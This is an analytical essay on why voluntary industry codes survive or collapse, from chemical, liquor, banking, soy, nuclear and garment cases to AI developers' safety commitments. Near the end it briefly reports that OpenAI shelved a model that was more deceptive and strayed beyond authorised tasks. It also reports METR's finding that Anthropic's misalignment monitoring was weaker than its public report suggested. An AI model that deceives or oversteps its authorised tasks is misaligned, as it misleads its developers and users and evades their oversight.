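Economists analyse such agreements as a repeated game, in which the same firms decide every year whether to follow the code. Suppose a firm earns *C* a year while everyone follows the code, *D* while it cheats undetected, and *N* once the code has collapsed. The other firms discover cheating after *T* years, and everyone then abandons the code for good. The firm values each pound of next year's profit at *δ* pounds now, so if *δ* is 0.9, £100 next year is worth £90 now.

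Keeping the code forever is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings in *D* for *T* years and *N* from then on, which is worth [*D*(1 − *δ*^*T*) + *δ*^*T* *N*]/(1 − *δ*). The firm therefore does at least as well by keeping the code if

*δ*^*T* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

With *C* = 10, *D* = 15 and *N* = 6, the right side is 5/9. *δ* must exceed 0.56 if the other firms find out after one year, 0.75 if they find out after two, and 0.89 if they find out after five.

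A firm that may close within the year gives less weight to next year's profit. At an interest rate of 8%, a firm with a 5% chance of closing within the year has a *δ* of about 0.88 (0.95/1.08), and would keep to this code even if cheating took four years to discover. A firm with a 50% chance of closing has a *δ* of 0.46, and would cheat even if the others were sure to find out within a year.

If *C* is below *N*, the right side is greater than 1, and no firm can be patient enough to satisfy the condition. The six Cournot firms are in this position because they earn 51 with the code and 73 without it. A fine could stop individual firms from cheating, but the members could still vote to end the code. A code like this can last only if something outside the market makes its collapse less profitable than keeping it. For example, if ending the code would lead to regulation that cut each firm's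 profit from 73 to 30, and cheating took a year to discover, a *δ* of 0.82 would be enough.

The formula also assumes that one cheat brings down the whole code. In an association of 180 firms, the other 179 probably won't abandon a useful code because of one offender, so the offender can free ride and go on earning *D*. Firms can also free ride without joining, because, as Nash points out, non-members enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association's work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of *adverse selection*, in which the firms with the most to hide are the keenest to join.

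### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main code, Responsible Care, shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the code in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls also showed that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful firm could do little on its own about the industry's poor reputation.

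The association made the code a condition of membership. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste, for example, by using less paper in its offices. Each firm graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any firm for falling short.

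King and Lenox used government records from 1987 to 1996 of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they expected from a plant of its size and type.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the code began. This is weak evidence of adverse selection, because most of them already belonged to the association and had to accept the code to stay in it. Better evidence is that the firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 also tended to be dirtier than those that stayed out. But the firms that left tended to be dirtier too, so the membership did not become noticeably dirtier over time.

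After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to other plants of the same size and type. This gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared firms only with themselves before and after joining or leaving, but few firms joined or left. They advise caution about concluding that the code slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it didn't speed it up.

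Members may have looked worse because they measured their emissions more carefully. The code may also have helped indirectly, if campaigners turned their attention to companies outside it. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during the period. Lenox later attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

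The Responsible Care code survived. The same article reports that by 2002 the industry had replaced the old practices with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the code. In its first years, though, Responsible Care would not count as a surviving commitment under the definition used here, because there is no sign that it changed its members' emissions.

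### The distillers' advertising ban

American liquor companies agreed in 1936 not to advertise on the radio, and extended the ban to television in 1948. The Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998) explains the ban as a concession to people angry about the end of Prohibition. Anyone with a television could spot a breach at once, so *T* was close to zero, and the ban lasted for decades.

The distillers' advertising ban did not apply to beer or wine. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits fell from 44% of the American alcohol market to 29%, while beer rose from 45% to 59%. In 1995 brewers spent $626 million on television advertising. The ban may have had little to do with the distillers' decline, since analysts also blamed healthier lifestyles and stricter attitudes to drink-driving. But many distillers believed it was hurting them, and in the game their beliefs about *C* and *N* determine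 what they do.

In 1995 executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, wrote a 27-page memo on returning to broadcast advertising and decided to start quietly, on cable and local stations. Seagram showed a whiskey commercial on a cable channel in March 1996 and on a Texas television station in June, and complained that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996). Its rivals could have punished it, but several preferred to follow. In November the trade association's policy board, whose members sold about 90% of the country's spirits, voted unanimously to end the ban.

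President Clinton condemned the decision, and several members of Congress threatened to legislate. Their threat was weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because in May 1996 the Supreme Court had struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. That ruling made it unlikely that a complete ban on broadcast liquor advertising would survive a legal challenge. In the game, the ruling raised *N*, because distillers had less to fear if their code collapsed.

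Much of the restraint outlived the code because broadcasters had policies of their own. CBS, ABC and NBC all said they had no plans to accept liquor advertisements, according to the Associated Press' *Liquor Industry Falls Off Wagon*. NBC ran a vodka advertisement in December 2001, but dropped its plan to accept liquor advertising a few months later under pressure from Congress. By then, liquor advertisements had appeared on more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*. Distillers stayed in business both with and without the ban. The French company Vivendi bought Seagram in 2000, but not because of Seagram's advertising.

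### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The banks' climate alliance had both weaknesses, since outsiders could barely check what members did and membership became a liability. It launched in 2021 with United Nations backing. Members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets for the most polluting sectors within 18 months of joining. The alliance could remove a bank that didn't report its progress, but it was unclear what would happen to one that reported but fell short.

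In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) used the European Central Bank's records of nearly all corporate loans in the euro area. They compared how members and other banks changed their lending to the same industries, and in some tests to the same firms, so a fall in a polluter's demand for loans wouldn't look like a bank's decision to lend less. Members did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted any more than other banks did. The estimates rule out an effect larger than 2.6%. Members did not charge polluters higher interest rates or finance more renewable power, and their borrowers were no more likely to reduce emissions.

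The banks' environmental and social ratings still improved substantially after they joined. The study covers only the first few years of a promise for 2030 and 2050, so some members may have intended to act later. But up to that point, membership had given them a reputation for restraint while losing them almost no business.

A code that requires little gives its members hardly any reason to cheat, but also little reason to defend it. After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, the six biggest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, followed by Canadian and Japanese banks (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Jessop, 2025). The alliance gave banks more flexibility in their climate targets in April 2025, but its remaining members voted to close it that October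 (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). Its guidance on setting targets is still available to any bank.

### The Amazon soy moratorium

Unlike the banks' alliance, the Amazon soy moratorium had a practical effect. In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking the American traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to deforestation. Within three months, the trade associations whose members bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy had agreed that their members would not buy soy grown on newly cleared land. They later set the cut-off date for clearing at July 2008. A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies used satellite images and a public register of farms to draw up a yearly list of offenders, and traders had to check their suppliers against it.

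Deforestation was already falling when the moratorium began, and the government was tightening its own controls. To separate the effects, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, compared land suitable for soy with land that isn't. After 2006, the yearly deforestation rate in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on the soy land than elsewhere. In the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium didn't apply, it fell by 0.42 points more. The difference is about 0.56 points. The study's full model, which estimates all the comparisons together, gives an effect of 0.66 points (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.98).

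The moratorium reduced deforestation on the land at risk by 35% over ten years, or about 18,000 square kilometres of forest, though some of the clearing may have moved to the Cerrado. The effect depended on whether anyone could catch offenders. In the state of Mato Grosso, the moratorium had no detectable effect where the working group did not monitor and farms were not on the public register. With either monitoring or registration, the deforestation rate fell by about 1.1 percentage points, and with both it fell by 1.5.

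Farmers resented the moratorium because it was stricter than the law, which lets a landowner in the Amazon clear up to 20% of a property. Mato Grosso and other soy-growing states responded with laws that took tax breaks away from companies whose environmental standards exceeded legal requirements. In the game, such a law lowers *C*. If a trader earns 10 under the moratorium and 6 without it, losing a tax break worth 5 cuts its profit under the moratorium to 5, so it does better to leave. The traders' customers had also changed. The moratorium suited European buyers, but they now take less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation*.

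The biggest traders announced on 25 December 2025 that they planned to leave the Amazon soy moratorium, as Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026) reports. Their trade association said that individual companies could stay in and give up the Mato Grosso tax breaks. By July 2026 the moratorium's website no longer listed any companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). In August the Supreme Court held that both the moratorium and the state laws were constitutional. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*, notes that the traders' association now refers to the moratorium in the past tense.

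Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the end of the moratorium will lead to the loss of another 1.4 million hectares of forest over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. The forecast assumes that the effect measured up to 2016 would have continued. The study was funded by the environmental group WWF, whose Brazilian branch helped to run the moratorium. Most of the traders still have their own policies against deforestation. But if one trader refuses soy from newly cleared land, the farmer can now sell it to another, whereas under the moratorium only about a tenth of the market was open to him.

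### Nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry had a stronger reason to hold its members to its standards. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants inspect and grade each site about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the chief executives of the other companies, who can put pressure on a colleague whose plant gets a bad grade.

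INPO also has penalties that Responsible Care lacked. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. INPO can also pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had reported findings to the commission twice by 2000, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. After the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty, INPO told the owner's board in 1988 that senior management was to blame. The company's chairman and president both left that year.

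Each operator also has a stake in how the others behave. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and federal law would require every operator to contribute more than $150 million per reactor to the compensation. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox cite, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He noted that it had few members to watch and that regulation limited competition between them. For many years most nuclear operators were local monopolies whose regulated prices covered their costs, so an operator that spent more on safety had little risk of losing customers.

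INPO may not be a very costly commitment, however, because a plant with fewer faults runs for more of the year. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% in recent decades. Better operation accounts for part of that increase and would have paid for many of the precautions. Since 2013, several reactors have closed because they could not compete with cheap natural gas, but INPO has continued to inspect the others.

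### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands compete much more fiercely on price than nuclear operators do. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of mainly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations. About 200 companies eventually joined.

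Independent engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and published the results. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. The brands also agreed to help make the repairs affordable, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. They brought two cases in 2016, and both ended in settlements. In one, the brand paid $2.3 million, mostly to repair its suppliers' factories. By 2018 the factories had fixed roughly 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

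The contract ran for five years, so the brands could not vote to end it when public attention faded, the way the distillers and bankers ended theirs. They signed a successor in 2018 and an international version in 2021, and have since extended the scheme to Pakistan. The cost to the brands was modest, since each one's yearly fee was capped at $500,000 and factory owners paid for much of the repair work. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies formed a separate inspection scheme, which did not include unions as parties and ended in 2018.

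The Accord had less secure political support in Bangladesh, where factory owners objected to its power over them and a court ordered its Dhaka office to close. After long negotiations, a new council controlled jointly by factory owners, brands and unions took over the inspections in 2020. The brands' commitment has survived, but factory owners now help run the inspections of their own factories.

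### Comparing the six codes

| Code | How others detect cheating | Penalty | Rivals outside the code | Harm to all from one firm's accident | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care, before outside audits** | Firms grade themselves | Expulsion, never used | Most chemical firms, though mainly small ones | Large | Open to self-regulation |
| **Distillers' ban** | Anyone can see a breach | None beyond criticism | All brewers and winemakers | Small | Wanted the ban kept, but could hardly enforce one |
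| **Banking alliance** | Banks report on themselves | Removal for not reporting | Many lenders | Small | Hostile in the United States |
| **Soy moratorium** | Satellites and a farm register | Farms lose most of their buyers | About 10% of the trade | Moderate, through boycotts | State governments hostile |
| **INPO** | Inspectors from other plants | Higher premiums, or closure by the regulator | None | Very large | The regulator backs it |
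| **Bangladesh Accord** | Independent engineers | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Many North American brands | Large | Mixed |

Some codes collapsed even though violations were easy to detect. Distillers could see each other's advertisements and soy traders could see cleared land in satellite images, but both groups openly abandoned their codes. A large shared danger didn't guarantee an effective code either. Bhopal had damaged every chemical company's reputation, yet Responsible Care did little at first. King and Lenox suggest that its members were protecting their image more than the environment, and a trade association can improve an industry's image without reducing pollution.

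Under INPO and the Accord, unlike the other four, an outsider could impose a serious penalty on a member, whatever the other members wanted. Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, similarly argues that effective codes depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Political approval alone is a poor substitute for the threat of a penalty. Distillers could ignore Clinton's criticism once the Supreme Court had made a statutory ban unlikely.

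Six well-known cases can't show how much each factor matters. INPO and the Accord both began after disasters, which may have made their members unusually willing to accept penalties. Both organizations are also fairly young. The distillers kept their radio ban for 60 years, longer than INPO has existed, before dropping it. An observer in 1980 would have called the ban a success.

### How antitrust law can end a code

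Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that reduce competition. A code does this almost by definition, because its members agree not to compete by polluting more or buying from cheaper, less careful suppliers. Codes and cartels are stable under the same condition. The codes most likely to last without outside help are those that raise their members' joint profits, and regulators have good reason to be suspicious of them.

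In the United States, the National Association of Broadcasters had a code of this kind that limited how many minutes of advertising its members could show each hour. The limits spared viewers some interruptions, but they also made advertising time scarcer. If stations cut their advertising by 20% and the price per minute rises by 30%, their revenue goes up by 4% at advertisers' expense.

The Justice Department sued the association in 1979. In 1982 a federal judge ruled that its ban on advertising two unrelated products in a spot shorter than a minute was illegal. The association settled the rest of the case that year, and in early 1983 it gave up the whole code, including standards on violence and children's programmes that the government had not challenged. Fear of further lawsuits can therefore lead an association to drop parts of a code that might have been lawful.

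Antitrust law also weakens codes that survive, because it often restricts how competitors may punish one another. King and Lenox cite this as one reason the chemical industry's association had so little control over its members. In Brazil, the competition authority investigated the soy traders as a possible cartel and in 2025 ordered them to suspend the moratorium under threat of penalties, according to EHN's *Brazil lifts soy ban, opening Amazon to deforestation ahead of climate summit*. If the traders had used the moratorium to pay farmers less, prices should have been lower where it applied, but Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between those areas and others nearby. By July 2026 the investigation was on hold.

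Companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately, as the television networks did when each refused liquor advertisements, but then they can't be sure that their rivals will do the same. A legislature can give them that assurance. In 1990 Congress gave broadcasters a three-year antitrust exemption so that they could agree on guidelines about violence, and passed a law limiting advertising during children's programmes. AI developers that want to make joint safety commitments may need similar permission. Rausch and colleagues propose that the Brazilian government publish a list of soy farms with no recent deforestation, which each trader could use without consulting its rivals. But under the laws that Brazil's Supreme Court has upheld, a trader that bought only from those farms could still lose its tax breaks.

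## AI developers' safety promises, kept and dropped

AI developers have made most of their safety promises individually, so each company can easily withdraw its own. Each also decides whether a model has become dangerous enough for a promise to apply. The record is short and comes mostly from companies that were growing fast, so it is better evidence about whether commitments survive than about whether the firms that make them survive.

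### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. Some safeguards were meant to prevent misuse, and others to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If a model was about to reach one of these capabilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company called the policy a "public commitment" not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

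Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic widened it in the second version to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The table combines their account with the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

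| Version | Effective | Main changes to the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell short |
| **2.0** | October 2024 | Widened the exception and allowed six months between full tests instead of three |
| **2.1** | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| **2.2** | May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
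| **3.0** | February 2026 | Withdrew the promise to pause, and added regular public risk reports |
| **3.1** | April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic could still choose to pause |
| **3.2** | April 2026 | Let the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic request outside reviews |
| **3.3** | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| **3.4** | July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research, and allowed Anthropic to show full risk reports to fewer staff |

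A page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists version 3.4 as the latest.

The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help to amateurs trying to make chemical or biological weapons, so it introduced the stricter safeguards the policy called for. They include classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Many busy teams had to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost as reasonable.

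Anthropic also changed some requirements that it found hard to meet. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and doubled the time allowed because it thought rushing made the tests worse. It removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered in the same month that it first had to apply the standard, arguing that such thefts would add little to the risk. These changes may well have been sensible, but they made the policy easier to keep. Someone who checked only whether Anthropic was following the current version would have missed them.

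### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger future ones, including security against hackers working for governments, to a list of recommendations that it said it "cannot commit to following" by itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on every developer's models. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. That could leave the world less safe than if Anthropic had carried on. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

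Anthropic had other reasons too. It had expected tests to reveal clearly when a model became dangerous, and hoped to use that evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, but the results did not establish that they could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had also shown little interest in strict rules. Some planned safeguards may be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND considers the highest level in its own scale of security against theft "currently not possible".

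Karnofsky's main concern is that the promise gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. Suppose a company must pause if a model has probably crossed a threshold, and a pause would cost $5 billion. If its testers put the chance at 55%, lowering their estimate to 45% would save the company that money, and no outsider could prove them wrong. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but says he felt the pressure.

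On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out. A model with that ability would have crossed a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the most demanding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old requirements by then would take a pause, possibly of several years, or a slowdown with much the same effect.

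Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it became very expensive to keep. It had kept the promise for two and a half years, but at fairly low cost, so those years are weak evidence that Anthropic would ever have paused for long.

The collective-action argument goes further than the excuse that "someone else will do it anyway". An arms exporter who uses that excuse claims that refusing to sell would change nothing, while Anthropic claims that pausing alone could make things worse. Its argument depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that a pause would not lead rivals or governments to slow down. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and the public would see it as a false alarm if there were no clear evidence of danger. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning. The second assumption is that Anthropic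 reduces the danger by staying near the front. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes this, but accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Other critics said the company's employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always mentioned what might happen if rivals did not adopt similar restraints. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

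Anthropic announced and explained the change openly, which is better than dropping the promise quietly, as many companies did with their emission targets. But a company can benefit from a promise long before it has to keep it. Amodei says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. If the promise to pause attracted some of them, or persuaded them to accept less money, Anthropic kept that benefit without ever carrying out a long pause. Nobody has published figures on how many recruits this describes.

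Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to support it. They saw three options for a company that couldn't provide the safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, use the exception, or admit that it would not pause alone. They preferred the last because it was honest and because the new risk reports also cover models Anthropic uses internally. They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers would weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

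Anthropic has survived and kept its 2025 safeguards, but it has dropped its promise to pause. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should. It already had that freedom, and the statement does not oblige it to pause.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google dropped a simpler promise. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It let the drone contract lapse. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

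Google removed its list of banned AI uses in February 2025. In a blog post, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis referred to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead the technology's development. That July, Google was one of four AI developers to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Google dropped the pledge after less than seven years. Unlike a discount grocer, Google could easily have kept it and stayed in business. Its managers had changed their view of the work, and no outside body had the power to block the decision.

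### Promises made to governments

Companies have also made safety promises to governments, which seldom check them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about the promises they made in 2023. The average score was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score means that outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise, because it could guard its weights well without publishing how.

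At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such a framework by March 2026, including Anthropic. A company could keep this part of the promise by publishing a very weak framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries and gave them scores between 8% and 35%.

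In Seoul, Anthropic and other companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. However, each company sets its own limits, so it can avoid a breach by changing them.

California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but the companies still largely decide how strict those frameworks are.

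The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades developers on a wider range of conduct. In its summer 2025 index, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The overall grade combines research, disclosure and policy, so a company's grade could rise even if it dropped a costly promise.

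### Restraint in 2026

Developers nevertheless held back several products in 2026, and Anthropic refused a large customer's terms.

| Developer | Restraint | Known price |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Kept its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June | Four months of wider sales, value unknown |
| **Anthropic** | Refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions | A contract worth up to $200 million, and exclusion from other defence work |
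| **OpenAI** | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | At least a month's delay |
| **Moonshot** | Removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 9.5 percentage points on a hacking test |
| **Anthropic** | Delayed the main training run of its next model | At least six weeks |

Anthropic held back the Mythos-class models because they were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix their own systems first. Anthropic therefore gave up less than four months of revenue from the models. A developer can also keep using a model internally while withholding it from the public, so holding it back need not slow the company's research.

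OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Its safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Businesses don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a better product probably made up for some of what OpenAI gave up by waiting.

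The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability, which some customers want. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model much better at hacking than the last one. Changing the training data suits this model because anyone can download it and remove safeguards added after training.

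### How much a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if its security and alignment had not improved enough. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

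Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

The benefit to everyone else may be much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought this was slightly too low. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping its research. The company can therefore spend the six weeks improving its methods for the January run.

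The forecasters were more impressed by Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. They estimate that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Anthropic could easily end the experiment, and these estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

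The two estimates of the pretraining delay are compatible, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gave up and Lifland was describing what the world gained. A restraint can be expensive for the firm and still do little good. Other restraints could do a lot of good at little expense, and a company that wants to reduce danger at the lowest cost would look for those.

In February, Karnofsky had written that no leading developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The November delay doesn't contradict him, because the policy didn't require it and whether six weeks is significant depends on which estimate one uses.

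### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic is the clearest case of an AI developer being penalised for keeping a safety promise. It refused to give the American military unrestricted use of Claude, seeking assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products in defence work. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said contained similar limits.

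Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

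The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That could be a problem for any developer that wants to restrict how customers use its products, because enforcing a restriction usually requires some continuing control. The government made restraint more expensive than the market alone would have, as the Brazilian states did when they withdrew tax breaks from soy traders.

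Both Anthropic and its commitment had survived as of mid-November. Google gave up a similar restraint under much less pressure, which suggests that this outcome was not inevitable. But the contract was small for Anthropic, worth at most about 0.25% of the $81 billion it raised when it listed on the stock market that month.

### What outsiders can check

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Outsiders can confirm that a release was late, and the Pentagon dispute left a court record. But they usually can't tell what the company would have earned otherwise, or whether it would have delayed anyway to fix a fault. They can also check only part of Moonshot's sacrifice. Anyone can test the model it released, but the 90.5% score came from a version the public never received.

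Companies also judge their own progress. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, built the automated system that looked for weaknesses, and compared the results itself.

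METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, with better access than most outsiders get. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

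METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR isn't a complete outsider, since Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies with it in 2023, but its criticism suggests that this connection did not make it lenient.

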